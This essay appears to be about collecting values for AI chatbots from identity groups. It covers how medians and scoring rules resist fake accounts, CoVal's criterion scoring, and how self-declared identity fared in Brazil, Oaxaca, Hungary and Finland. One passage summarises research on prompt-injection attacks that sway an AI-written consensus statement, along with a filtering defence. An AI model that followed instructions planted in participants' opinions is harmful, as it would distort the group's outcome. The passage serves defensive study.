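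Current datasets are far from meeting this condition. Community Alignment has about 65 comparisons per annotator, and Wojtowicz and colleagues described its responses with 15 features, so $\sqrt{d/n}$ is about 0.48. Multiplying that by the number of labellers, which is in the thousands, makes the second term too large to guarantee anything. The method might still work well on such data, but the proof gives no reason to expect it.

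Its other assumptions are also strong. A chatbot's features aren't fully independent, because it can't always become more cautious without becoming less direct. The proof also treats the median weight as close to the average, which is reasonable only if opinions are spread fairly evenly around the middle. Suppose 980 people give jokes about D's religion a weight of +0.1 and D's 20 members give them −10. The average is about −0.1, but the median is +0.1, so the model would tell as many such jokes as possible even though this lowers the average benefit.

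### How many fake accounts a median can withstand

A median limits what one liar can do, but enough fake accounts can overwhelm it. Suppose a developer asks the 20 true members of group D how readily a chatbot should tell jokes about their religion, from 0 (never) to 10 (always). Eight answer 1, six answer 2, four answer 3 and two answer 9. Impostors then join and all answer 10.

| False members | Average | Median |
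|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 2.9 | 2 |
| 9 | 4.8 | 3 |
| 15 | 5.7 | 3 |
| 17 | 5.9 | 9 |
| 21 | 6.3 | 10 |

Nine impostors nearly double the average but raise the median by only one point. After 15 impostors, the median jumps because the middle answer now comes from one of the two true members who answered 9. With 17 impostors, the median is still an answer that a true member gave, but it hardly represents the group.

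*From Trust Scores to Driver Decisions* (2026), a paper about warnings that vehicles send each other, proves that a weighted median stays between the lowest and highest honest values as long as attackers hold less than half of the total weight. The proof also applies to people's ratings. Under the equal group weights described earlier, the people who claim to belong to D together hold a quarter of the total weight. Impostors in D therefore couldn't control a weighted median of all participants on their own, but they could control the median of D.

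An experiment in another field shows the same limit. In *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026), ten genuine participants trained a medical model together without sharing their records, while sybils sent random noise. Simple averaging performed worse with two sybils and collapsed with five. The median withstood a minority of sybils, but with ten, the model's predictions were no better than chance.

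Organisers can protect the median further by favouring the status quo. *Safe Voting* (2020) describes a rule by Shahaf, Shapiro and Talmon that first checks whether the median is above or below the current setting. The rule then discards a fixed share of the most extreme votes on that side and recalculates the median. If the new median is not on that side, the current setting stays.

If the chatbot's setting is 2 and nine impostors have raised the median vote to 3, discarding the nine highest votes brings the median back to 2, so the setting stays at 2. But if there were no impostors, and 11 members wanted a 4 while nine wanted a 2, discarding the nine highest votes would also keep it at 2, against the wishes of the majority.

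### Limiting what a group can gain

Strategyproofness concerns individuals, but Kim and colleagues limit what a whole group can gain by misreporting. In their method, a group consists of everyone who ranks the same response first. For each response $i$, the developer finds the rival that does best against it and notes the share of people, $u_i$, who still prefer $i$. No more than this share can rank $i$ first. The model then gives each response with probability

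$$\pi_i=\frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j}$$

Suppose 50% of people rank three responses X, Y, Z, 30% rank them Y, X, Z, and 20% rank them Z, Y, X. Half prefer X to Y and half prefer Y to X, so $u$ is 0.5 for both. It is 0.2 for Z. The model gives X about 42% of the time.

Now the first group pretends to like Y least. Only 30% of people then appear to prefer Y to Z, so $u_Y$ drops to 0.3 and the model gives X 50% of the time. The group can't do any better, because it already ranks X first and so can't raise $u_X$, and it can't push a rival's $u$ below the share of people who rank that rival first.

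This reasoning leads to a general limit. If a share $w$ of people rank a response first, they can't raise its probability above

$$\frac{u}{u+1-w}\le\frac{w+1}{2}$$

The simpler limit on the right isn't much use for small groups, since it would let a group of 2% raise its favourite to 51%. The limit on the left is often far tighter. If the group's favourite has 10% support against its strongest rival and at least that much against every other, the group can't raise it above about 9%.

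Kim and colleagues tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. Misreporting gained a group's favourite film an average of 6.1 percentage points under standard RLHF, but less than 0.1 points under a version of the new method that slightly favours the majority's choice. But people preferred the film recommended by the fully proportional version to a random one only about 60% of the time, compared with 78% for RLHF.

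Because $w$ is a share of those who took part, fake accounts raise the limit too. If 20 people among 1,000 rank a response first and an operator adds 100 accounts that do the same, $w$ rises from 2% to almost 11%. The groups also do not have to match any declared identity, since members of one religion may have different favourites.

### One person's criterion in CoVal

The scoring rule for OpenAI's CoVal dataset gives a lot of influence to criteria that only one person has rated. Hitzig and colleagues calculate how much a criterion contributes to a response's score as

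$$\bar r\,\sqrt[4]{m}$$

where $\bar r$ is the average rating, from −10 to +10, and $m$ is the number of people who rated it. They add up the contributions of all the criteria a response meets and divide by the highest achievable score. The fourth root gives more weight to criteria with more raters, but this weight grows slowly.

If one person writes a criterion and rates it 10, it contributes $10\times1=10$. A criterion that 16 people rate 5 on average also contributes $5\times2=10$. With 81 raters, an average of about 3.3 would contribute the same amount. If the developers had added up the ratings instead, the criterion with 16 raters would have counted eight times as much as the one with a single rater.

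Participants could therefore influence the score more by writing a criterion than by rating one. Someone who changed their rating of a criterion with 16 raters from +10 to −10 would lower its contribution by 2.5. A criterion they wrote themselves could add 10, and nobody could vote it down because other participants never saw it. Wording the same demand in three different ways could add 30. Using the median wouldn't help, because each of these criteria has only one rating.

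Such criteria are probably common. Each prompt had 15.4 criteria on average, and each participant saw six ready-made ones. If everyone saw the same six, participants wrote at least nine per prompt on average.

OpenAI also made a shorter version of CoVal, which keeps up to four highly rated criteria per prompt that don't conflict and scores a response by the share of them it meets. Choosing criteria by average rating would rank one that a single person rated 10 above one that several people rated 5, so one person's demand could make up a quarter of the score. This is less likely because language models first merge similar criteria and people review the results.

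None of this shows that anyone manipulated CoVal. Its participants were recruited, so outsiders couldn't simply join. Hitzig and colleagues also offer the score as a diagnostic and say that a higher score isn't always better. The rule would be riskier if a developer trained a model to maximise the score or let anyone on the internet write criteria. Developers could reduce that risk by having other participants rate new criteria before counting them, though people unaffected by a small group's legitimate demand might then give it a low rating.

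### When a language model writes the summary

Some organisers ask people to write down their opinions and use a language model to turn them into a consensus statement. The model determines how much each opinion counts, and a participant can try to influence it through prompt injection, which means putting instructions to the model in the text they submit. A proof of strategyproofness covers only misreported preferences under a fixed rule, so it doesn't protect against prompt injection.

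In *Prompt Injection Vulnerability of Consensus Generating Applications in Digital Democracy*, Gudiño, Contet and colleagues (2025) tested such attacks on opinions from a British experiment in which small groups discussed public policy. They replaced one opinion in a group with an attack and checked whether this changed the consensus statement's stance (agree, disagree or neutral). All three language models they tested were vulnerable, especially when supporters and opponents were evenly balanced.

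They then built a defence that filters out suspicious texts and reduces each remaining opinion to a position and a short list of reasons. They also trained the model to identify the group's overall position. The defence helped mainly when opinion clearly leaned one way. When a group was evenly split, the model still sometimes reported clear agreement or disagreement, even when nobody had attacked it. Reducing opinions to short lists can also lose nuance, which matters if organisers want to know why a group objects.

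The attacker's text was one of only three to six in each group. But a larger consultation wouldn't necessarily be safer, because a successful instruction can change the whole summary no matter how many other people have written. Organisers can make this easier to notice by also asking everyone to tick "agree", "disagree" or "unsure", counting the answers without a language model, and comparing the count with the statement.

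## Reasons for and against letting people declare their own identity

When a man says he is a woman to get into a paid study, the claim is plainly false, because he doesn't believe it. It is harder to say whether the claim is false when someone with one Sámi grandparent calls himself Sámi and the Sámi Parliament disagrees. (The Sámi are the Indigenous people of northern Norway, Sweden and Finland and of north-western Russia.) Before organisers can keep out impostors, they have to decide what makes a claim of membership true.

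### Four tests of membership

Organisers could decide whether someone belongs to a group based on the person's own statement, whether the group accepts them, an official record or family descent, or how other people see them. For most people, all four methods lead to the same result. The table shows some invented but ordinary cases where the results differ.

| Person | Own statement | Acceptance by the group | Record or descent | How others see them |
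|---|---|---|---|---|
| A man with a Black father and a white mother | Mixed | Both sides of his family accept him | Descent from both | Black |
| A woman who converted to Judaism with a Reform rabbi | Jewish | Reform communities accept her, Orthodox ones generally don't | A conversion certificate, no Jewish ancestors | Usually not Jewish |
| An Indigenous man whose parents never registered | Indigenous | His community accepts him | Descent, but no record | Depends on where he lives |
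| A transgender woman whose passport says "male" | Woman | No body decides | Male | Some see a woman, others a man |
| A woman with chronic pain | Disabled | No body decides | A diagnosis, but no disability benefit | Not disabled |

A single test can also give conflicting results. The Indigenous man has the descent but lacks the record, and the convert belongs to one Jewish community but not to another. Acceptance by the group means little as a test for women or disabled people, because no council admits members to those groups. Someone can also meet an official test for an identity he doesn't claim. A deaf man may receive a disability benefit but consider himself a member of a linguistic minority, not disabled.

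A "false claim" can therefore be insincere, meaning the person doesn't believe it, or merely contested, meaning they believe it but fail some other test. Insincere claims fail even the test of self-identification, because that test depends on what people actually consider themselves to be. The workers who changed their answers to qualify for paid studies were insincere, and organisers who accept self-identification don't have to accept such claims.

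### What the international standards say

The clearest support for individual choice is a single sentence in *General Recommendation 8* (1990) from the UN Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination, which monitors the UN treaty against racial discrimination. The sentence bases membership of a racial or ethnic group on "self-identification by the individual concerned", but only "if no justification exists to the contrary". The recommendation doesn't define what would count as a justification.

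Article 1(2) of Convention 169 of the International Labour Organization (ILO), a 1989 treaty on indigenous and tribal peoples, makes self-identification as indigenous or tribal "a fundamental criterion for determining the groups" that the treaty covers (reproduced in ACHPR 2021). Other criteria include descent from the population that lived in a place before conquest or colonisation. The article concerns whether a people considers itself indigenous, not whether a particular person belongs to that people. Finland's government nevertheless cited it as if it covered individuals too, according to the UN Human Rights Committee's *Views adopted by the Committee under article 5 (4)* (2019).

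The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (United Nations, 2007) gives the group more say than the individual over who belongs. Under Article 33, indigenous peoples may determine "their own identity or membership in accordance with their customs and traditions", and may choose the members of their institutions by their own procedures. Article 9 gives individuals a right to belong to an indigenous community, but again according to that community's customs.

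Article 3(1) of the European Framework Convention for the Protection of National Minorities gives every person who belongs to a national minority the right "freely to choose to be treated or not to be treated as ...", and forbids any disadvantage from that choice. This wording presupposes that the person belongs to the minority. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Framework Convention for the Protection of National Minorities* (1995) confirms that nobody may pick a minority arbitrarily, because the choice is "inseparably linked to objective criteria relevant to the person's identity". It adds that the treaty creates no collective rights, so the treaty gives a minority no power to decide who belongs to it.

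In practice, the treaty's advisory committee leans further towards the individual. The Council of Europe's *Thematic commentary No. 4* (2016) treats the objective criteria as a way to review someone's choice rather than as a definition they must meet first. Others may question a self-identification only in rare cases, for instance when someone makes it solely to gain an advantage, and especially when this reduces what real members receive. Paid impostors fit this example fairly well. The commentary also lets people name several identities, or identify differently on different occasions, so an inconsistent answer doesn't by itself prove that someone is lying.

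### When a person and a people disagree

The individual's choice and the people's right to decide came into direct conflict in Finland. The Sámi Parliament there speaks for the Sámi on language, culture and their status as an indigenous people, and the authorities have to negotiate with it over matters such as land use. Under the law that applied in 2015, voters had to consider themselves Sámi and also meet one of three conditions:

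- They, a parent or a grandparent had learned Sámi as a first language.
- They descended from someone whom a land, tax or population register listed as a mountain, forest or fishing "Lapp".
- A parent had been on the electoral roll, or could have been.

In 2009 the UN racial discrimination committee advised Finland to give more weight to self-identification, and Finland's Supreme Administrative Court relied on that advice. Before the 2015 election, the court heard 182 appeals from people the Sámi Parliament had kept off its electoral roll, and added 93 of them. The Sámi who complained to the committee said that in at least 53 cases the court had relied on an "overall consideration" without showing that the person met any of the three conditions. In a parallel complaint, Tiina Sanila-Aikio, then the Sámi Parliament's president, said the court had admitted one of two siblings with the same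 family history and rejected the other. By her account, the siblings' cases differed only in how they had described their identity.

The UN Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination, whose advice the court had followed, then found against Finland. Its *Opinion adopted by the Committee under article 14 of the Convention* (2022) concluded that the rulings could "artificially modify" the electorate and had violated the complainants' right to take part in public affairs. The committee explained that its 2009 advice had asked only for "adequate" weight. The UN Human Rights Committee had reached a similar result in Sanila-Aikio's case in 2018, reasoning that diluting an indigenous people's vote can harm every member.

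The 93 new voters made up about 1.5% of a roll of some 6,000. Sanila-Aikio estimated that at least two of the Parliament's 21 members owed their seats to changes in the roll, but the ballot was secret, so nobody can check this. Finland called the alleged harm hypothetical. Olivier de Frouville, a member of the Human Rights Committee, cited an allegation that self-identification could open the roll to 512,000 people whom the Sámi Parliament doesn't recognise. That is about 85 times the size of the current roll, though it includes anyone who might get in, whether or not they have tried.

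Both committees accepted limits on the Sámi Parliament's discretion. The UN Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination accepted that courts may review the Parliament's decisions, which must not be arbitrary or exclude people in breach of human rights law. *Saamelaisia koskevat suositukset* (2021), a collection of recommendations concerning the Sámi, records that the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers asked Finland in 2020 to agree with the Sámi on a system that balances self-government against free self-identification. Finland has since reformed the law, according to Demokraatti's *Kun tuki loppui, se näkyi heti meillä* (2026).

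### Why take people at their word?

People usually know more about their own upbringing, faith and family than any organiser could find out. But they can be sincerely wrong, for instance if they believe a false family story that a great-grandmother was Indigenous. Belonging also depends partly on whether a community regards a person as one of its own, which the person can't know from introspection alone. Organisers can reduce this difficulty by asking narrower questions. Most people can say which of their grandparents spoke Sámi, even if they are unsure whether that makes them Sámi, and hardly anyone knows a person's faith or gender better than that person does. But people who know the truth may still have a reason to hide it.

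Overruling someone's account of who they are is also an affront to their dignity, and having to prove their identity to a stranger can be humiliating. Members of the group can reply that their own dignity suffers when outsiders speak in their name. This is a serious objection to giving outsiders influence, but organisers can record what people call themselves and decide separately how much their answers count. For example, a dataset may describe someone as Sámi by their own account without treating their vote as a Sámi vote.

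Requiring proof of identity can put people in danger. A baptism certificate or a letter from a gay support group could do its holder great harm if the wrong people saw it, and the Council of Europe notes that members of some persecuted minorities still won't tell any official body their ethnicity. A personhood-style credential could protect people from the organisers by proving membership without revealing a name. But whoever issued the credential would first have to establish who belonged, and might keep a list, which would be dangerous for people whose group has been persecuted.

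The last reason for self-declaration is the harm done by states that assigned identities themselves. Nazi Germany and apartheid South Africa did so to persecute people, but less brutal systems have also done harm. Canada's registration law stripped Sandra Lovelace of her Indian status because she had married a man without it, although a man who married a woman without status would have kept his. Other governments refuse to recognise that a people exists, and Asia Pacific Forum's *The United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples*, a manual for human rights institutions, describes self-identification as particularly important in those cases.

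Coercion caused this harm, and checking a voluntary claim to a benefit is a different matter. The Sámi Parliament itself wanted objective conditions. But new checks often reuse old classifications. For example, one of Finland's three conditions depended on whether an official had once written "Lapp" in a register.

Together, these reasons support a strong presumption in favour of accepting what people say about their own identity. They don't apply when someone doesn't believe their own statement, and they are weaker when the statement gives that person power over others.

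### Why let the group decide?

A people that can't decide who takes part in its institutions may lose control of them. The UN Human Rights Committee makes this point, noting that individual members can enjoy their culture only if the group can maintain it. Pirita Näkkäläjärvi, then a member of the Sámi Parliament and now its leader, told Euronews (2022) that the Sámi were asking only to determine their own membership, as international law already allows.

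A group can't vote on who belongs to it until some people already count as members. In practice, institutions start with people whose membership nobody disputes, and those people rule on the harder cases. This works tolerably well unless the founders are already one faction of a divided group.

Supporters of group control also argue that members understand their customs and family ties better than a court or a company does. That is probably true, but members may also have self-interested reasons to exclude people. A council can refuse rivals, dissenters or people who married outsiders, and cite tradition as the reason. The majority in the Sámi Parliament doesn't recognise some Finns who identify as Sámi, and *In Finland, Sámi rights take central stage in national politics* reports that the Centre Party presents itself as their defender. Outsiders can't easily tell whether such people are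 intruders or have been wrongly excluded by a narrow definition, and some may well be intruders while others have been wrongly excluded.

International law limits a group's power over its members. In *Kitok v. Sweden*, the Human Rights Committee held that a restriction on a member's rights must have a reasonable and objective justification and be necessary for the "continued viability and welfare of the minority as a whole". Kitok, a Sámi man who had been unable to regain membership of his reindeer-herding community, lost partly because he could still graze his reindeer, hunt and fish. A right of appeal to someone outside the group also limits the group's power, provided that the outsider reviews whether the decision was arbitrary and doesn't decide the case afresh.

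The argument does not work well for groups without a representative body, such as Muslims, women or disabled people, because nobody can speak for all of them. If a developer asked one mosque association to confirm who is Muslim, the developer would have chosen which Muslims count, and the association's approval would only make that choice less visible.

### Why ask for outside proof?

The claimant may want the fee or the extra influence, and the group's council may want to keep its majority, so both may have a stake in the decision. An outsider with fixed criteria could in principle treat everyone alike. The case of the two Sámi siblings shows why fixed criteria matter, since the judges were outsiders but weighed each case as a whole.

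Fixed criteria can nevertheless be consistently unfair. They favour people whose ancestors appear in the archives, and the unregistered Indigenous man would fail them every time. The UN Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination also warns that if states use different criteria, they may recognise some groups and refuse others. An AI developer who relied on official records in 20 countries would adopt those differences, so participants with the same background could count as Indigenous in one country but not in another.

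Defenders of verification can reply that organisers should accept several kinds of evidence. The European Court of Human Rights took roughly this position in *Ciubotaru v. Moldova* (2010), about a man who wanted the state to record him as Romanian instead of Moldovan. The court accepted that a government may ask for objective evidence of ethnicity. It still ruled against Moldova because the law required him to show that official records had listed his parents as Romanian. This gave him no real chance to use other evidence, such as his language.

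However, wider evidence takes more judgment to assess, which brings back the inconsistency that fixed criteria were meant to remove. A developer that decides whose membership is genuine also decides who may object to its product. It could hand the task to an independent body, but that body would still have to choose a definition of the group, and any check will turn away some true members.

### What the label is for

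Much of this disagreement is easier to settle once organisers say why they need to know which group someone belongs to. They may want to learn about participants' experience, give a group its share of influence, or get a people's consent.

Suppose a developer wants to know what it is like to hear jokes about group D's religion. The people who hear them may include a convert whom the congregation has not yet accepted, a man who left the religion years ago but whose surname still links him to it, and someone of another faith whom strangers mistake for a member, as often happens to Sikhs taken for Muslims. A membership register would leave out all three, so for this purpose organisers need people's own statements and an account of how others see them.

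Organisers can ask participants directly both how they identify and how others see them, for example whether strangers assume they belong to a particular religion. Guessing from names or language would be a poor substitute, and the Council of Europe rejects such inferences in data collection. Organisers would still have to screen for insincere answers.

Dividing influence among groups is mainly a matter of counting, and the test for who belongs to a group has to match the one used for the population figures behind the shares. In the example with population weights, D makes up 8% of the population and its 20 participants each count four times. If the 8% comes from a census in which people stated their own religion, organisers should let participants state theirs too. If they instead admit only the five who are on a congregation's register but keep D's share at 8%, each of those five would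 count about 16 times and would represent many people whom the register leaves out. Organisers who prefer the stricter test also need a population figure based on it.

People with more than one identity are harder to count. The Council of Europe wants data collectors to let people state several affiliations and to process them properly. Under equal group weights, someone who names D alone counts 12.5 times. Someone who belongs to both C and D would count about 15.6 times if organisers included them fully in both groups, which gives people a reason to add groups. If organisers instead split that person evenly between the two, they would count only about 8 times, so people of mixed background could gain by leaving one group out.

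Self-identification is riskier when developers gather values than in a study of experience, because people may lie about their identity to gain influence. Organisers who use it have good reason to cap the weights, so that a false claim gains less, before they start asking for proof of identity.

No collection of individuals can give consent on a people's behalf. A developer might, for example, want its chatbot to retell an indigenous people's sacred stories. Article 31 of the UN Declaration gives indigenous peoples the right to control their cultural heritage. Under Article 18, they take part in decisions through representatives they choose, and Article 19 requires states to seek their free, prior and informed consent through their own institutions. That duty does not apply to companies, but a developer that claims to have a people's consent should have to ask the same institutions, because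 it is claiming the same thing.

Even if 500 participants had perfect proof of Sámi descent, the developer would learn only what those 500 Sámi people think. To get the group's consent, the developer would have to ask a body such as the Sámi Parliament, whose own rules determine who takes part, with some protection against arbitrary exclusion. Where no such body exists, the developer can report what people in the group said but can't claim that the group agreed.

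A project may need more than one of these tests. It could invite anyone who calls themselves Sámi to describe how chatbots treat them, and separately ask the Sámi Parliament whether a model may use Sámi stories. Organisers go wrong when they collect a label for one purpose and use it for another, for instance by adding up the self-declared participants' answers and announcing that the Sámi approve.

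## What happened where declared identity carried a reward

Several countries give people university places, candidacies or votes because of the group they say they belong to. These rewards are worth far more than a survey fee, and rivals, classmates or officials often learn of the claims, which makes false ones easier to find. Even so, the record is good for only one Mexican election, fair for Finland and a few Brazilian universities, and poor for Hungary and New Zealand.

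### Brazil's racial quotas

Since 2012, all federal universities in Brazil have had to reserve places by income and race. Half of the places go to applicants from public schools, and part of that half goes to those who say they are black, brown (*pardo*) or indigenous. At the Federal University of Rio Grande do Sul (UFRGS), a quarter of all places are reserved for this second group. *Racial and income-based affirmative action in higher education admissions* (Zeidan, de Almeida and colleagues, 2023) reports that the racial quotas raised the share of Black students and that affirmative action improved the outcomes of the students it was meant for.

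Universities at first accepted applicants' declared race without checking it. A school certificate shows where someone studied, but no similar document shows whether they are brown. A white applicant who would otherwise have been rejected could therefore win a place by declaring a different race.

Many claims are also hard to call true or false. *Pardo* is a broad category, and *Seeing race like a state* explains that national stories of racial mixture have long encouraged Brazilians to describe themselves as mixed. A light-skinned applicant with one Black grandparent may sincerely tick *pardo*. Any count of "fraud" depends on how the person counting classifies such applicants.

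The evidence of abuse comes from individual universities. At three universities in the state of Minas Gerais, people who were not Black took reserved places by saying that they were. The University of São Paulo, which has its own quotas, expelled six students from its schools of medicine, dentistry and nursing in July 2021, according to The Rio Times' *Brazil's São Paulo University expels six students for quota fraud*. It had expelled one other student in 2020, who had also claimed an income he could not document. These seven expulsions show that the university enforces the penalty, but they are weak evidence of how many students lied.

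Black movements and student groups demanded a check, and universities responded with committees that decide whether an applicant's declaration is believable. Before the quota law came up for review in 2022, federal universities had 94 such committees. Most see the applicant in person and judge by appearance. One school's criteria, which The Brazilian Report describes, were "strictly phenotypical" and covered skin colour, hair, and the shape of the mouth and nose. Judging by appearance makes sense if the quotas are meant to make up for discrimination and people discriminate by appearance, since a white-looking applicant with a Black grandparent has then probably not suffered much discrimination. But a list of facial features also suggests that race is an objective classification, as one critic told the magazine, and many Brazilians find that hard to accept in a country with so much racism.

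*Ethno-racial heteroidentification committees* concludes that the committees both stop fraud and deter it. *Racial heteroidentification committees for admission to federal universities* found that the number of self-declared Black applicants admitted to UFRGS fell significantly after the university set up its committee in 2018. That fall could reflect prevented fraud, but it could equally reflect real members whom the committee turned down, or who stayed away because they didn't want strangers to inspect their faces. Admission figures would look the same in each case, so neither finding shows how accurate the committees are.

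Some committees also ignored legal requirements for how they should work, which harmed applicants who were entitled to a place. Some brown students came to see their own race differently after going through the process, so the check can change the self-description it is supposed to verify.

### Oaxaca's candidates of 2018

The southern Mexican state of Oaxaca held municipal elections in 2018 under a gender parity rule. Each party or coalition had to put women at the head of half its lists for town councils. To stop parties from giving women only the towns they expected to lose, the state electoral institute sorted each party's towns into six blocks by past results and required an even split in every block. Article 16 of its guidelines added that transgender, transsexual, intersex and muxe candidates would count towards parity under the gender they declared. (Muxes are Zapotec people from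 the Isthmus of Tehuantepec who are born male, take on women's dress and traditional roles, and identify as a third gender.)

Parties could exploit Article 16 to keep a man they preferred, such as a sitting council leader, without giving up a place to a woman. According to TEPJF's *SUP-JDC-304/2018 y acumulados* (2018), the judgment of Mexico's federal electoral court, the parties submitted their lists in March. On 7 April the institute gave them five days to correct faults, including shortfalls of women. Some parties responded with statements, apparently signed by the candidates, declaring that 15 people already registered as men were women. Eight of the 15 were standing for the top position, each in a different town, and the other seven were their substitutes. Two further candidates had declared themselves women from the start.

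The state electoral institute, IEEPCO, approved all 17 on 20 April. Four days later a rival challenged one of them, who had won the previous election as a man. Transgender groups then complained that the parties were usurping trans identity. The first complainant listed in the institute's resolution (IEEPCO, 2018) is a muxe organisation, so the people Article 16 was written for were among those who most wanted it enforced.

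The institute then overcorrected. It suspended all 17 candidacies on 11 May and cancelled them on 1 June, including those of the two candidates who had been consistent throughout. It also reprimanded four parties and took 18 months of ordinary public funding from two others.

On 21 June the court overturned that decision because the institute had used the wrong procedure, which also cancelled the parties' punishments. The court then examined the registrations itself, removed the 15 from the top positions and restored the other two. One judge dissented on those two.

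The court's reasoning is relevant to anyone who accepts self-identification but suspects a lie. It held that a declaration is enough for registration and that officials must presume good faith. They may not demand a corrected birth certificate, for which most Mexican states, including Oaxaca, had no simple procedure. They also may not expect a candidate to look or behave in a particular way, because people express their gender differently. If there is clear evidence that someone made the declaration to gain an undue advantage, officials must investigate using what they already have, without putting new burdens on the person.

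The evidence was the order in which the documents appeared. The 15 had stated on their registration forms that they were men, and the new statements appeared only after the institute had demanded more women. The court said that a declaration isn't false merely because it is late. But it was not entirely consistent about how much proof it needed. It began by requiring "clear, unequivocal and irrefutable" elements and ended by relying on a reasonable doubt about whether the declarations were authentic, a much lower standard.

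The 15 faced mild consequences. Those who hadn't withdrawn moved down to second place on the same list, behind the first woman on it. The two candidates whom the court restored had spent about six weeks off the ballot for something they had not done. The court also asked the national electoral institute to investigate the parties, partly because at least one document seemed forged.

### Hungary's minority self-governments

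Hungary lets its recognised minorities, such as the Roma, Germans and Slovaks, elect local bodies called minority self-governments. In the 1990s these elections took place on the same day as the municipal ones, and Arcanum's *Minority Self-governments* explains that every voter in a town could vote for the minority's candidates. Voters did not have to claim membership of the minority, so people from the majority could choose its representatives without lying or breaking any rule.

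Suppose a town has 1,000 voters, of whom 60 belong to the minority. If a tenth of the other 940 decide to vote in the minority's election, they cast 94 votes and outnumber the minority even if all its members turn out. They need no bad intentions to do this, and some may just have liked a candidate's name.

People had more to gain from standing for election than from voting. A minority self-government gave its members a public position, and a 1990 law also let minority candidates join the ordinary town council with fewer votes than others needed. The number of self-governments rose from 822 after the 1994 and 1995 elections to 1,367 local ones after the 1998 elections, with the number of Roma ones growing most. Arcanum presents this as a success for the system, which it may well be, but the same growth would appear if outsiders were setting up some of these bodies. Because the ballot was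 secret and open to everyone, there is no way to check who elected them.

In October 2005, Parliament changed the law so that people had to register as members of a minority before they could vote in its elections, as MINELRES's *Minority news from Hungary* (2005) reports. Candidates had to declare that they were willing to represent the minority, and state whether they knew its language, culture and traditions and whether they had ever held office for a different minority. MINELRES's *Hungary*, an account of the new rules, adds that anyone could read these statements. But officials published only the number of names on the voters' list, restricted access to it, and destroyed it once the results were final.

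The last question for candidates was presumably aimed at people who stood for one minority at one election and another at the next. Someone might genuinely belong to both, but voters could at least see the change and judge it.

Keeping voters' names secret made sense in a country where some minorities had good reason to fear official lists, but it also meant that neighbours could not see the names and object to them. After the reform, outsiders who could previously have voted legally had to make a false declaration to do so, which hardly anyone could detect. That may have deterred casual participants, but probably not an organised group.

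The new requirements did not deter many candidates. MINELRES's *Hungary* (2006) counts 16,190 candidates in the first elections under the new law, spread across 1,437 settlements, about 44% of the country's total. These figures don't show how many voters or candidates belonged to the minority, before or after the law changed. Voters still qualify by declaring their membership and registering, according to the National Election Office. Its *Nominating candidates and lists for National Minority Self-Government Elections* adds a condition that a few individuals can't easily meet alone: an election must be called where at least 25 people in the municipality gave that nationality in official data.

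### The Sámi Parliament's electoral roll

In Finland, a person who joins the Sámi Parliament's electoral roll gains one vote among about 6,000, which hardly seems worth lying for, but some outsiders have a strong interest in who sits in the parliament because it has a say over mining permits and state land. Olivier de Frouville of the UN Human Rights Committee cited an allegation that anti-Sámi organisations were helping people who were not Sámi to apply, because of the economic stakes. He noted that Finland had not disputed the allegation, but that does not prove it. Even if it is true, it does not show how many of the 93 people whom the Supreme Administrative Court admitted in 2015 had such help. *End Sámi Parliament?*, by Indigenous Peoples Major Group, reports that at least one of the 93 went on to stand for election and win a seat.

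The 93 are also a poor measure of fraud because many, perhaps all, sincerely considered themselves Sámi. For example, the court admitted one woman who met none of the objective conditions but had shown strong devotion to the Sámi language and culture.

The dispute took up the Sámi Parliament's time and money. In September 2015 the parliament had three to five working days to respond to nearly 200 appeals. Early the next year it had to pay €11,645 in legal costs to 27 people who had successfully challenged its decision to hold the election again. Sanila-Aikio also complained that internal disagreements, often about how to deal with the Finnish state, were delaying the parliament's work while a new law on state forests and a treaty on salmon fishing went ahead.

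In February 2019, the committee published views telling Finland to review the conditions for joining the roll. The Supreme Administrative Court then changed how it interpreted those conditions, but its earlier rulings on individual voters remained final. In 2023 the Sámi Parliament's election bodies did not follow those rulings and left nearly 70 people off the roll. The omissions affected the outcome, so the court annulled the election and ordered a new one. According to The Barents Observer, 72 people were to be added to the roll for the new election.

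In January 2026 Finland's deputy ombudsman reprimanded the election bodies for refusing to follow the rulings. *Reprimands to the Sámi Parliament and its Executive Board and legal secretary* (Parliamentary Ombudsman, 2026) treats the refusal as unlawful but less blameworthy because they had relied on the recommendations of international human rights bodies. The deputy ombudsman also asked the government to consider how to protect the rights and culture of two smaller groups, the Forest Sámi and the Inari Sámi.

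Finland's parliament passed a reform in June 2025 by 150 votes to 27. The Sámi Parliament welcomed it, mainly because it removed the condition based on old registers of "Lapps", which the Sámi Parliament considered records of people's livelihoods, not their ethnicity. An independent board will now hear appeals, and the Supreme Administrative Court will take a case only if it grants permission.

To join the electoral roll for the 2027 Sámi Parliament election, applicants must consider themselves Sámi and show that they, a parent, a grandparent or a great-grandparent learned Sámi as a first language. One such ancestor out of the 14 is enough. In its application form, *Hakemus merkitsemisestä vuoden 2027 saamelaiskäräjävaalien vaaliluetteloon* (2026), the Sámi Parliament asks for documents that prove both the family relationship and the ancestor's language. In its *Statement on the Reform of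 the Sámi Parliament Act*, the Saami Council supports a language test but objects to counting great-grandparents, because such a distant ancestor does not guarantee a living connection to the culture.

People can also join the roll through a parent who is or was on it, but only if that parent was registered for an election held in 2027 or later. Parents therefore can't pass on a place on one of the older, disputed rolls to their children. Officials are also rechecking everyone on the 2024 roll, who stay only if they meet the new conditions. Radio Canada International's *Sami self-governing reform headed to Finnish Parliament* mentions criticism that this could take the vote away from people who already have it. The number affected won't be known until the new roll is complete.

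### New Zealand's Māori roll

New Zealand reserves some seats in its parliament for electorates in which only people on the Māori roll can vote. This case differs from the others because applicants declare their descent. In a letter answering a public request for information, the Electoral Commission (2023) explains that descent is the test, and that the law does "not allow a person to self-identify as Māori" in order to enrol. The law treats anyone who doesn't say whether they are of Māori descent as someone who is not. People of Māori descent may choose either the Māori roll or the general roll.

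Descent is a narrower question than identity and in principle has a true answer, but the Commission still depends on what applicants say about their ancestors. In its letter, the Commission mentions no ancestry checks, penalties for false answers or cases of abuse.

A false answer would also achieve very little. Everyone has an electorate vote whichever roll they are on, so a person who falsely joined the Māori roll would only swap a vote in a general electorate for one in a Māori electorate. According to the Parliamentary Counsel Office, the size of the Māori roll helps determine how many Māori seats there are and where the boundaries run. A very large campaign of false enrolment could therefore in theory add a seat, but everyone who took part would lose their vote in their general electorate.

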